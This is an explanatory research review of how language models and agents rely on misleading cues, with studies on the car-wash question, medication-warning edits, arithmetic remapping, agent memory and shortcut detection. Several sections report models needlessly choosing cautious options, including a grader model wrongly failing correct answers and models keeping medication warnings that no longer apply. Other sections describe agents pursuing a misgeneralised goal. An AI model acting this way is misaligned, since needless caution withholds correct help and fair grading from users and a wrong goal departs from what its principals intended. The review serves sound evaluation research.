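Larger models have become extremely good at mathematics despite any causal confusion left by pretraining, so the strong version of the scaling claim, that this confusion would make them stall, has not held up. When Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

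This does not refute Kirk and Krueger's narrower claim about passive training, because current reasoning models also learn from the results of their own attempts. Kirk and Krueger predicted a sudden leap if further training removed the confusion, and the rise on FrontierMath could look like that leap. But models, computing power and training methods all changed over the same period, and the scores do not show which of them mattered.

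Mathematics also suits these models, because its problems seldom involve a hidden confounder and a model can often check its own work. High scores on new and difficult problems are strong evidence that the models do not depend on shallow patterns in mathematics. The scores provide little evidence about how models handle decisions, such as the ice-cream seller's, that depend on something missing from the records.

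The ACED repair tasks are closer to that case, and GPT-6 Astra did far worse on them than in mathematics, but many of the failures there came from poor search. A better test would give one large model decisions that depend on a hidden common cause, both before and after its interactive training. If the model chose well only after that training, scaling passive training would not have been enough.

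## Tests of current models that change one fact at a time

Models that score well on hard problems can still fail easy ones. In February 2026, a social-media user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would have left the car at home. The company Opper AI then put the question to 53 models. On the first attempt, 42 said to walk, as the Romanian news agency Mediafax reported in *Testul de logică pe care-l pică aproape toate modelele de Inteligență Artificială*. Only five of the 53 answered correctly across repeated trials.

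Some of the right answers rested on reasoning as poor as that behind the wrong ones. Two models from Perplexity recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them would supposedly pollute more than driving 50 metres. The same argument would apply to someone going to the car wash only to buy a gift card, who doesn't need the car there.

### Changing the distance

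Li and colleagues measured how seven open models weigh the distance against the need to bring the car. They tried 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the words "walk" and "drive":

s = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

A positive score favours walking. The comparison was the same question about going out for coffee, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

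| Model | Coffee, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Average difference over all distances | Shortest distance at which it would drive to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
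| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

The need to bring the car lowers the car-wash score but does not remove the effect of distance. In six of the models, the score starts above zero and falls as the distance grows, much as the coffee score does. If the need to bring the car determined the answer, the score would be below zero at every distance. The correlation between the two curves was at least 0.80 in every model, and the same was true when the errand was to fill the tank or replace a flat tyre.

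GPT-OSS-120B recommends driving at every distance, but the need to bring the car affects its score no more than it affects most of the others. It gets the answer right because it has little preference for walking in the first place. With a coffee shop 10 metres away, its score of 0.9 amounts to a 71% chance of "walk", counting only the two words. Qwen3-4B lowers its score four times as much for the car wash, and still recommends walking there when it is 800 metres away. (Its scores are larger in general, so the two models' differences are not strictly comparable.)

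Li and colleagues call the difference between the curves roughly constant, but in Qwen3-8B it is 8.8 at 10 metres and 4.9 on average. The correlation can also be high whether a curve has moved down or shrunk towards zero, and shrinking would mean that the need to bring the car weakens the influence of distance. The researchers read the probabilities straight after the question, before the models could write out any reasoning, so the sweeps measure something like an immediate answer.

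### Removing the requirement

Suppose one model recommends driving to the car wash whatever the errand, and another always recommends walking. Neither model's answer depends on whether the car has to be there. On a test that asks only about washing the car, the first model would score 100% and the second 0%. If the test also asks about buying a gift card at the car wash, each model gets one question right and one wrong.

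Li and colleagues turn this into a measure they call selectivity. Let C be the choice that an unstated requirement calls for, such as driving:

S = P(C | the requirement applies) − P(C | it does not apply)

Both models have a selectivity of 0, while a model that recommends driving to wash the car and walking to buy the gift card has a selectivity of 1.

The researchers wrote minimal pairs of everyday questions. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp, so the object is no longer too heavy to carry. Five people judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios, and the researchers kept 100 in which at least four of the five agreed on the better choice and the edit reversed that choice. Ten models then answered each version seven times.

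| Model | Chose C when required | Chose C when not required | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
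| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

The first column of figures shows the accuracy an ordinary test would report. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 100% there, but it also chose the cautious option in 18% of cases where nothing called for it, and three models are more selective. GPT-5.4 scores 92%, but its accuracy averaged over both versions is 80.5%. All ten models chose the cautious option when it wasn't needed more often than they failed to choose it when it was, so the ordinary score overstates every model's accuracy.

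The human figure is probably too high, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios. The models tested are versions from July 2026 and do not include GPT-6 Astra. The results measure how often models fail on questions of this kind, but not how often people ask them.

Most of the missed requirements resembled the one in the car wash scenario. In the 16 scenarios where an object had to be at the destination, the models chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4 was right in 47% of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes.

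Needless caution can affect grading too. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade a sample of the answers. When the grading instructions described the requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in the versions where the requirement did not apply. Without that description, its grades matched the answer key in all 480 cases.

### Whether the car-wash failure is causal confusion

A model that recommends walking to the car wash is causally confused only in the weak sense that its answer depends on something that should not affect it in this case. On most errands, distance does affect whether people ought to walk. It stops mattering only when the car itself has to be at the destination. The brake light in the driving example, by contrast, never affects whether a driver ought to brake, so a model that relies on it treats a correlation as a cause.

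The models may instead be failing to identify the requirement. Li and colleagues tested this by adding a clause that stated the requirement without giving the answer, for example that the couch was far too heavy to carry. In cases where the requirement applied, accuracy rose from 80% to 97% for Llama 4 Scout and from 87% to 98% for GPT-OSS-120B. An irrelevant clause of similar length, about the colour of the couch's cover, made almost no difference. These models could therefore draw the right conclusion from the requirement when the prompt stated it.

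Telling models to look for requirements themselves did not help in the same way. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B to list the necessary conditions before answering, its accuracy fell by three percentage points on cases where the requirement applied. GPT-5.4's accuracy on these cases barely changed, but the model chose the cautious option needlessly in a further 5% of cases. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model in the main analysis reliably improved selectivity, by 0.041.

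Failing to notice a requirement cannot explain why models choose the cautious option when nothing requires it. They may associate certain places or objects with that option, or they may prefer caution in general. Such a preference can be reasonable when one mistake is worse than the other. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, but walking to the car wash to get the car washed defeats the purpose of the trip.

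The researchers changed only the distance in the question, so the sweeps are good evidence that the stated distance influences the answer. They cannot show how training produced that influence. The training text may contain many short errands on foot and very few exceptions, which would resemble the rare counterexamples in Nagarajan and colleagues' theory. Fine-tuning may also have rewarded advice that is healthy or good for the environment. According to Mediafax, the Llama and Mistral models gave saving fuel and helping the environment as reasons to walk. Outsiders cannot choose between these explanations without access to the training data. Correct answers are also hard to interpret, because newer models' training data may include online discussions of the car-wash question.

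### Medication warnings that no longer apply

In medicine, too, models can go wrong by applying a true causal claim too widely. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on questions built from published prescribing guidance. They changed a fact about the patient, such as age, pregnancy or kidney function, so that a warning started or stopped applying.

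One rule is that older adults need a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol if their creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 millilitres per minute. A question describes a 73-year-old man with a clearance of 52 and asks which of four painkillers needs a lower dose because of his kidneys. The correct answer is none. Lingshu-32B, a model adapted for medicine, identified that answer in its reasoning, but then argued that tramadol can build up in people with moderate kidney problems and chose tramadol.

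On average, the models were right 57.7% of the time when the changed fact made a warning apply and 37.1% when it made the warning stop applying. The table shows how often some of the newer models answered both questions in a linked pair correctly.

| Model | Warning applies | Warning no longer applies | Both questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% | 77.9% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.6% | 50.0% | 32.6% |
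| GPT-5.2 | 63.4% | 42.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| Average of all 28 | 57.7% | 37.1% | 20.0% |

Three models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, were no worse at withdrawing a warning than at applying one. MedGemma-27B, a medically trained version of Gemma 3 27B, scored about 22 points higher than the general model on each kind of question, so it was still more than 40 points worse at withdrawing warnings than at applying them.

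Here, the main problem does not seem to be that models overlook the changed fact. When they failed to withdraw a warning, their explanations mentioned that fact in 85.6% of cases. This is limited evidence, however, because a model can repeat a fact from the question without using it to choose an answer. The question format may also have contributed to the failures. When a warning stopped applying, the right answer often became "none of the above", and a general reluctance to choose that option would produce the same errors.

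Results on medical diagnosis are more mixed, because the same model can fail either to notice a changed fact or to use it. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. In each pair, the second case replaces the findings that distinguish the original disease from its closest rival, so that the rival becomes the correct diagnosis. The benchmark measures how often a model that diagnosed the first case correctly gives the same diagnosis for the second. This excludes cases in which the model didn't know the original disease, but a model that repeats its diagnosis may still lack knowledge of the rival. GPT-5 ignored the deciding findings in more than 35% of its errors. In the rest, it acknowledged them but analysed them too little or explained them away.

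*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reverses the task by asking six models to make the change themselves. Given a clinical question, each model had to find a small, medically plausible edit that would make a specified alternative answer correct. The models succeeded in 228 of 900 attempts. In 57.3% of the failures, the edit was plausible but too weak to change the answer, and in 26.0% it changed more than necessary. A model that relies on no misleading cue could still fail in this way if it does not know where the clinical threshold lies.

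### Arithmetic with different numbers

Experts have to check that an edit to a medical question has changed which answer is correct, but a program can calculate the new answer to an arithmetic problem. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) changed only the numbers in school word problems. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 48 + 48/2 = 72. In the new version, she sells 30 in April and a fifth as many in May, for a total of 30 + 30/5 = 36.

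The researchers took problems from three collections, using only those GPT-OSS-120B had answered correctly, and rewrote them with the same model's help. They discarded any rewritten problem that failed automatic checks. The table shows how many passed and how well three models answered them.

| Collection | Rewritten problems kept | Gemma 4 (31B) | DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
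| GSM8K | 38.8% | 74.2% | 80.6% | 87.8% |
| MAWPS | 93.9% | 98.2% | 96.6% | 98.8% |
| MultiArith | 96.1% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 100.0% |

Barker and colleagues report the GSM8K results as drops of 12 to 26 percentage points from 100%, but that baseline is right only for GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma 4 solved only 1,627 problems in the whole test, so it can have solved at most 86.3% of the original problems that GPT-OSS-120B had answered correctly. Even GPT-OSS-120B might have scored below 100% on a second attempt at the unchanged problems, because some of its original correct answers were probably lucky.

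Faulty questions may account for some of the remaining errors. The models did worst on the collection where rewriting was most difficult. GSM8K problems often mention the same quantity more than once, and if the rewriting missed a mention, the question would no longer match its answer. The researchers filtered out such errors by program but did not check every problem by hand. GSM8K problems are also longer and more varied, which could make the models themselves less reliable. The near-perfect scores on the other two collections are better evidence, and they count against the idea that these models can solve simple arithmetic problems only with familiar numbers. (Whether a model has memorised a problem or relies on a more general shortcut is a separate question.)

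#### Edits that should make no difference

Any edit can change a model's answer, even if it doesn't change the question's meaning. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured this by rewording standard test questions or adding typos, extra spaces and irrelevant characters to them. The most harmful kind of typo or spacing change lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning). The most harmful rewording lowered it by 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively. They ran each version of a question only once, so some of these drops may be due to chance.

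A difference of a few points between two versions of a question is therefore weak evidence that a model has mishandled the changed fact. This problem affects the car-wash study less, because adding an irrelevant clause changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points and the errors had a consistent direction. Models reacting at random to small edits would often have made the cautious choice only when it was not required, but across 100 scenarios and ten models, this was the usual response just once.

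### Misleading patterns in an agent's memory

Some agents store and retrieve records of past tasks, so they can pick up misleading patterns even after training. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. When the task is to heat something, the agent retrieves records that mention a microwave, and the right action is to go to the microwave. The kind of task is a confounder because it determines both what the agent retrieves and what it should do. The agent may start going to the microwave whenever its retrieved records mention one, which works until it retrieves such a record during a different kind of task.

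The researchers distinguish this case, where the shared cause is visible, from one where nobody has recorded it, such as a preference the user never stated. They also test patterns that arise because an agent stores only some of its experiences. If an agent keeps a record only when the task was unusual or the method was new, every ordinary task in its memory will have a new method, even if the novelty of the method has nothing to do with the kind of task.

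The table gives results for Qwen3.6-27B in ALFWorld, without memory and with four memory systems. The last three columns show how often the agent's reasoning followed a misleading pattern.

| Memory system | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Visible shared cause | Unrecorded shared cause | Selective storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
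| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

Every memory system made the agent more accurate on ordinary tasks and much more likely to follow a misleading pattern. AriGraph had the largest effect on both. The paper attributes these effects to retrieval by similarity or association, since whatever helps the systems find a useful record also helps them find a misleading one.

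These results are stronger evidence of causal confusion than the car-wash question. The language model is the same in every row, so the difference comes from the memory. Researchers can also read the memory, which they can't do with the training data of most released models. However, the researchers chose tasks that would trigger misleading patterns, so the percentages do not measure how often agents follow such patterns in ordinary use.

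The agent's mistakes can also feed back into its memory, because its actions are recorded there. If it goes to the microwave for the wrong reason, it adds another record linking the word to the action. This resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, except that the false evidence can remain after the conversation ends. In the experiments, one misleading record often lowered accuracy for several later steps, although the agent sometimes partly recovered.

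The researchers tried to reduce the problem by changing how the agent stores and ranks its records. They took each record's numerical representation and subtracted the average for all records made in the same situation, leaving what was specific to that record. They also ranked records lower if their relevance seemed to depend on the situation in which the agent made them. With Llama 4 and G-Memory in ALFWorld, the agent then followed patterns with an unrecorded cause 38.3% of the time, down from 57.6%. Its accuracy on ordinary tasks rose from 83.4% to 91.0%, but those tasks were not designed to mislead it, so the gain may simply come from retrieving more useful records.

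## How to tell causal confusion from other causes of failure

A model can do worse under new conditions for reasons other than causal confusion. It may have memorised the old test questions or seen too little training data like the new case. It may also lack a skill, react to harmless changes in wording, or competently pursue the wrong goal. Any of these can lower accuracy, so a drop in accuracy out of distribution is not enough to identify causal confusion. The direction of the errors and the changes that remove them are more informative.

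| Explanation | Errors to expect | What to change, and the expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Causal confusion | Errors in the direction of the cue, and success when the cue agrees with the truth | Remove the cue: accuracy rises where the cue was misleading |
| Memorised test items | The old answer to a familiar question, even after an edit has made it wrong | Write new questions of the same kind: accuracy falls, whether or not they contain the cue |
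| Too little training data near the new case | More errors the less a case resembles the training data, in no fixed direction | Add examples from the new conditions that keep the cue's link to the answer: accuracy rises |
| Missing skill | Errors wherever the task needs the skill, with or without the cue | Remove the cue: accuracy barely changes |
| Sensitivity to wording | Different answers to questions that mean the same | Reword the question but keep the cue: answers still change |
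| Goal misgeneralisation | Skilled actions that serve another goal | Score the actions by that other goal: the score is high |

A failure may have more than one cause, and some tests do not tell the causes apart. If researchers add training data from the new conditions, the cue may be wrong in some of the new examples. An improvement would then fit both causal confusion and a shortage of data. The table therefore specifies examples in which the cue still agrees with the truth.

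In one set of experiments, robots that had learned rewards from people's preferences behaved badly, and the experimenters took this as evidence of causal confusion. Kirk and Krueger thought it more likely that the models generalised badly because they had learned a hard task from limited static data, without pretraining.

In imitation learning, small errors can also compound without any misleading cue. Spencer and colleagues cite a theorem about a policy that errs on a share ε of steps in situations the expert visited. Over T steps, it can make up to T²ε errors, because each error may lead to situations the expert rarely visited. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is up to 10 errors, compared with 0.1 if errors did not lead to more errors. A network can therefore predict held-out recordings well but drive badly, even if it doesn't rely on a misleading cue such as a brake light.

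### An invented example

Suppose researchers write each yes-or-no question in three versions that have the same right answer. A cue suggests the right answer in the first version, suggests the wrong answer in the second, and is absent from the third. The models and figures in this example are invented.

| | Cue agrees | Cue conflicts | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 40% | 80% |
| Model B | 61% | 59% | 60% |

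Model A is relying on the cue, because it does worse than guessing when the cue conflicts with the truth. Confusion alone would at worst reduce it to guessing. Its odds of being right are 4 to 1 without the cue, 19 to 1 when the cue agrees with the truth, and 2 to 3 when it conflicts. The cue therefore multiplies the odds by about 5 when it is right and divides them by 6 when it is wrong, which is what we would expect if the model combines the cue with other evidence.

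Model A makes 60 errors per 100 questions when the cue conflicts with the truth and 20 when the cue is absent, so removing the cue eliminates two thirds of the errors. Something else must explain the remaining 20. An ordinary test could hide the errors the cue causes. If the cue agreed with the truth in 95% of the test's questions, Model A would score about 92%, and removing the cue would lower its score to 80%.

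Memorisation probably doesn't explain Model A's results, because a model that recalled a memorised answer would get all three versions of the question right. If the changed cue prevented this recall, the model should do about as well as it does on unfamiliar questions, and no worse than guessing.

Model B's results are evidence that it doesn't rely on this cue. It may lack the skill or have had too little relevant training data, but it may also rely on another cue that is the same in all three versions. With only 100 questions, the test could also miss a real effect of a few points.

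### Splitting a fall in accuracy

Statisticians can divide a fall in performance into parts. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, a 2023 paper, considers a model trained in West Virginia and used in Maryland. The model may do worse because Maryland has more of the kinds of people whose outcomes were already hard to predict, or because similar people have different outcomes there. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) writes this division as

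increase in error = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

Z₀ and Z₁ are the expected errors for a given input in the old and new places, and E₀ and E₁ are averages over the inputs in each place. The bracketed part comes from the change in inputs, and the rest comes from the change in how inputs relate to outcomes.

The mean squared error of the model that learned to predict ice-cream purchases in the sunnier town rises from 0.177 there to 0.216 in the cloudier town. Of this 0.039 increase, 0.025 comes from the change in inputs, because more people wear trousers in the cloudier town and trouser-wearers' purchases were already harder to predict in the sunnier one. The other 0.014 arises because the probability of sun given a person's clothes is different in the cloudier town. But the forecaster in the windowless room would make exactly the same errors, so dividing the increase this way cannot distinguish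 that forecaster from a causally confused model.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* looks for subgroups in which performance fell sharply. This could help researchers find cases where a cue misleads a model, but they would still have to change the cue to confirm that it caused the failures.

### Wrong causes or a wrong goal

An agent with the wrong goal can show the same pattern as Model A. The CoinRun agent succeeded when the coin was at the right-hand end and generally missed it when it was elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent can fail in this way without any confusion about causes, using an agent that has a correct model of its environment but the wrong goal. If two goals require the same actions in every training condition, training may produce an agent that pursues either one.

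Researchers can distinguish a wrong goal from lost competence by also scoring the agent on the goal it seems to pursue. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this and checks how well the agent performs where the two goals agree. One of its tests is a game in which a mouse collects keys to open chests. In the levels that distinguish the goals, the mouse can reach at most three chests, so carrying more than three keys suggests that it prioritizes keys too much.

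The mouse may value keys for themselves, or it may have learned that extra keys lead to more opened chests, which would be causal confusion. Telling these apart would require evidence of what the mouse expects extra keys to do.

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes a test in which the language model Gopher had to evaluate arithmetic expressions and could ask for the values of unknown variables. Gopher asked a redundant question even when there were no unknown variables. This behavior is consistent with both a learned goal of asking at least one question and a habit of following the format of earlier examples.

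### Shortcuts or memorised answers

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) gives the best test for distinguishing memorisation from reliance on cues. The models it tests read pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier classifiers kept much of their accuracy on MNLI, a widely used collection of such pairs, after researchers removed every noun, even though people often could not label the remaining text. The classifiers may have used surviving cues such as "not", which is common in MNLI's contradictions. Large language models might instead recognise the pairs from their training text.

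Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models and measured the share of above-chance performance that each one kept:

R = 100 × (accuracy after the change − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

With three possible answers, chance is 33.3%, so a model that falls from 90% to 70% keeps about 65% of its above-chance accuracy. ANLI has fewer simple cues than MNLI because its annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. With the nouns removed, every system that answered directly, including seven of the language models and RoBERTa, a smaller model fine-tuned for the task, kept 36% to 72% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference on MNLI, where the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 kept 68% and the 32-billion-parameter version kept 70%.

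Removing nouns also pushed some models towards a default answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI pairs, and by raw accuracy it kept only 22%. Correcting for its general preference among the three answers raised that figure to 49%. Part of a fall in accuracy can therefore come from a change in the model's default answer rather than from lost information.

#### Checking for memorised pairs

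Memorisation does not seem to explain the difference between the two collections, since that would require MNLI to be more familiar to the models than ANLI. The researchers hid a word that appeared nowhere else in the pair and asked Qwen3.8-27B to guess it. The model was right for 29% of MNLI pairs and between 27% and 34% of pairs in the three rounds of ANLI. They also searched the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3. It contained text from 21% of MNLI's premises and more than 70% of those in the first two rounds of ANLI, so models did worse without nouns on ANLI even though its source text was more familiar.

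They then compared pairs whose premises appeared in that data with pairs whose premises did not. In seven of 80 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero, and the differences went in both directions. Chance alone would produce about four such results. This is good evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, but the search could find only exact matches and covered only an earlier version of one model family's training data.

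#### New pairs with and without cues

The strongest evidence comes from 368 new pairs that no tested model could have memorised. Most of the premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote hypotheses for them, either in MNLI's style or under instructions to avoid its best-known cues. Volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers. The researchers kept 168 pairs in MNLI's style, 148 without the cues and 52 made from different versions of Wikipedia articles.

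The table shows the share of above-chance performance that each model retained. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes function words, including "not", "no" and "never".

| Model | No nouns: MNLI / ANLI | No nouns: new pairs with cues / without | Only nouns and verbs: new pairs with cues / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 / 29 | 72 / 47 | 49 / 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 / 19 | 75 / 57 | 50 / 62 |
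| OLMo 3 7B | 68 / 14 | 73 / 54 | 59 / 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 / 25 | 54 / 45 | 50 / 68 |
| GPT-4o | 56 / 26 | 60 / 51 | 56 / 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 / 25 | 53 / 49 | 46 / 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 / 23 | 52 / 37 | 42 / 68 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 43 / 38 | 50 / 42 | not tested |

Without nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the pairs with cues. When the function words went instead, the order reversed in all seven models tested. If the pairs with cues had simply been easier, they should have kept their advantage. (The hypotheses without cues were longer, though, and so may have had more nouns and verbs left, which could explain part of the reversal.)

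MNLI gave weaker support. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis was right for 54.3% of pairs. In the three models that performed best without nouns, removing nouns reduced accuracy by 2.0 to 7.5 points less on the pairs this classifier got right than on the others. Keeping only nouns and verbs reduced it by 2.3 to 4.4 points more on those pairs. The hosted models, which the researchers could access only through their providers, did not show this pattern reliably on MNLI, so they may still have memorised MNLI.

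Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, did not follow the pattern on the established collections and kept almost as much on ANLI as on MNLI. Its results come from only 400 items per task and could not be corrected for a default answer. It still did better on the new pairs with cues than on those without, so the cues affected it even when it reasoned.

These results show that cues help models when the nouns are missing, but they are weak evidence of how models handle complete sentences. Without nouns, guessing from "not" may be the best strategy available. The models did not need the cues when the pairs were complete. On new complete pairs without the cues, their accuracy was 93% to 98%, only 0.8 to 5.0 points lower than on pairs with them.

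Models can also answer questions without the supplied evidence because they already know the subject. This probably happened with BioASQ, which pairs biomedical yes-or-no questions with passages of evidence. Models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance when the passages were removed. The researchers found no sign of memorisation, and a classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer.

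### Shortcuts that involve no causal error

MNLI's annotators received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, often adding "not" to make a contradiction. Someone who knew this could use "not" to guess the label without any mistaken belief about causes. Unlike lighting the bulb in the driving example, adding "not" can also change the right answer, by turning a hypothesis that follows from the premise into one that contradicts it, or the reverse. A model that always associates "not" with contradiction is therefore using a relevant word without checking the hypothesis against the premise.

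Using context can also be sensible. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) gives the example of a bird feeder in a photograph of a hummingbird. The feeder does not make the bird a hummingbird, but seeing it makes people more confident too. The paper calls the feature harmful only if it alone makes a classifier answer "hummingbird" when no hummingbird is there. Accuracy on ordinary pictures does not test this directly, so the classifier has to be shown a picture of a feeder with no birds.

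Statisticians usually call any non-causal correlation spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* points out that applying this definition requires first working out what causes what. Experiments on a model can show which features it uses, but not how those features are related in the world.

### Finding and verifying unknown cues

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis knew which cues to look for, but *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) introduces a method for finding cues that nobody has listed in advance. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether an example contains it. It proposed 625 patterns for MNLI. The researchers removed duplicates and faulty programs, tested which patterns correlated with a label in two separate parts of the data, and selected ten.

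A correlation in the data does not show that a trained model uses the pattern. To test this, one language model edits an example to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the two sentences, and another checks that the relation is unchanged. The researchers then compare the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern:

Δp = p(label | edited example) − p(label | original example)

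A clearly negative average means that removing the pattern made the classifier less likely to give that label. Nine of the ten patterns had a clearly negative average in BERT, a small language model trained on MNLI, and six did in RoBERTa, a related model. Removing the overlap of more than two words between premise and hypothesis lowered the probability of "implies" by an average of 15.0 points. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of "contradicts" by an average of 7.9 points.

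The pattern that failed in both models paired "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Of the ten patterns, it had the strongest correlation with a label, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation does not guarantee that a model uses the pattern. This pattern is weak evidence for that conclusion, which is true in principle. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by an average of 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negation. It appeared in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples for a reliable result.

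In film reviews, words such as "awesome" and "stupid" correlated strongly with the label, but none of the 13 patterns tested passed. Replacing or removing the listed words while keeping the sentiment barely changed BERT's predictions. BERT was apparently responding to the sentiment and did not depend on those particular words.

The test can confirm that a model relies on a pattern, but not that doing so is a mistake. In UNMASK's results on online comments labelled for toxicity, words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect. Both models also treated the mention of a religion or ethnic group as a sign of toxicity. Relying on insults is different, because insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic.

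The edits are also imperfect interventions. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. An edit that removes one pattern may change other properties of the text, and the researchers often removed several patterns together, so the measured effect may be larger than the effect of any one pattern. UNMASK also misses cues that a short program cannot describe, such as a writer's style. The researchers had no trained model to test for another dataset, which contains preferred and rejected chatbot answers. UNMASK therefore found only correlations in it, such as one between apologetic refusals and the label, and it is not known whether any model relies on them.

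### Drawing the possible explanations

Researchers can make their assumptions easier to check by drawing them as a causal diagram, in which arrows show what influences what. Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf (2025), in *Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)*, recommend this for tests of language models. They discuss an earlier finding that a model did better on arithmetic questions whose numbers appeared more often in its training data, and give three diagrams:

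- The frequency of a number in the training data influences both its use in test questions and the model's accuracy.
- Numbers differ in an otherwise unexplained "difficulty", which affects accuracy.
- Some unknown factor makes frequency and accuracy correlate, although frequency has no effect on accuracy.

A model's accuracy on questions about a number may correlate with that number's frequency in the training data because frequency affects accuracy, because the two share a cause, or because frequency influences which numbers testers put in the questions. Choosing the numbers uniformly at random rules out the last explanation. Only retraining the model with different frequencies would show whether frequency affects accuracy.

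A diagram can also show which comparison is missing from a test. Leeb and colleagues draw one path directly from the underlying problem to the model's response and another through the wording of the prompt. A minimal pair changes both the problem and the wording, so researchers also need a version that changes only the wording, such as the prompt with an irrelevant clause in Li and colleagues' car-wash study.

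Leeb and colleagues acknowledge that the available data often fit several diagrams, but they still consider an imperfect diagram useful if it leads to a prediction that an experiment could contradict. An arrow in a diagram does not show that the influence exists, and a diagram that omits the real cue may look as plausible as one that includes it.

### Looking inside the model

To study how a model produces an answer, which the answer alone doesn't show, researchers can copy part of the model's internal activations from one input into another and see whether the answer changes. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) does this in Qwen2.5, swapping activations between questions whose answers the model had probably memorised and questions it had to reason about, to find the parts of the network that trigger recall. Such experiments could distinguish recall from reliance on a cue, but only if the researchers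 first sort the questions correctly.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether a model's answer will be correct by checking whether the model computes the intermediate results that a correct answer needs. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. The researchers first find where the model represents the necessary comparisons, then change something irrelevant, such as the currency symbol, and check whether the model still computes them. Across five tasks, their best method improved predictions of correctness under new conditions by an average of 13.84% over earlier methods.

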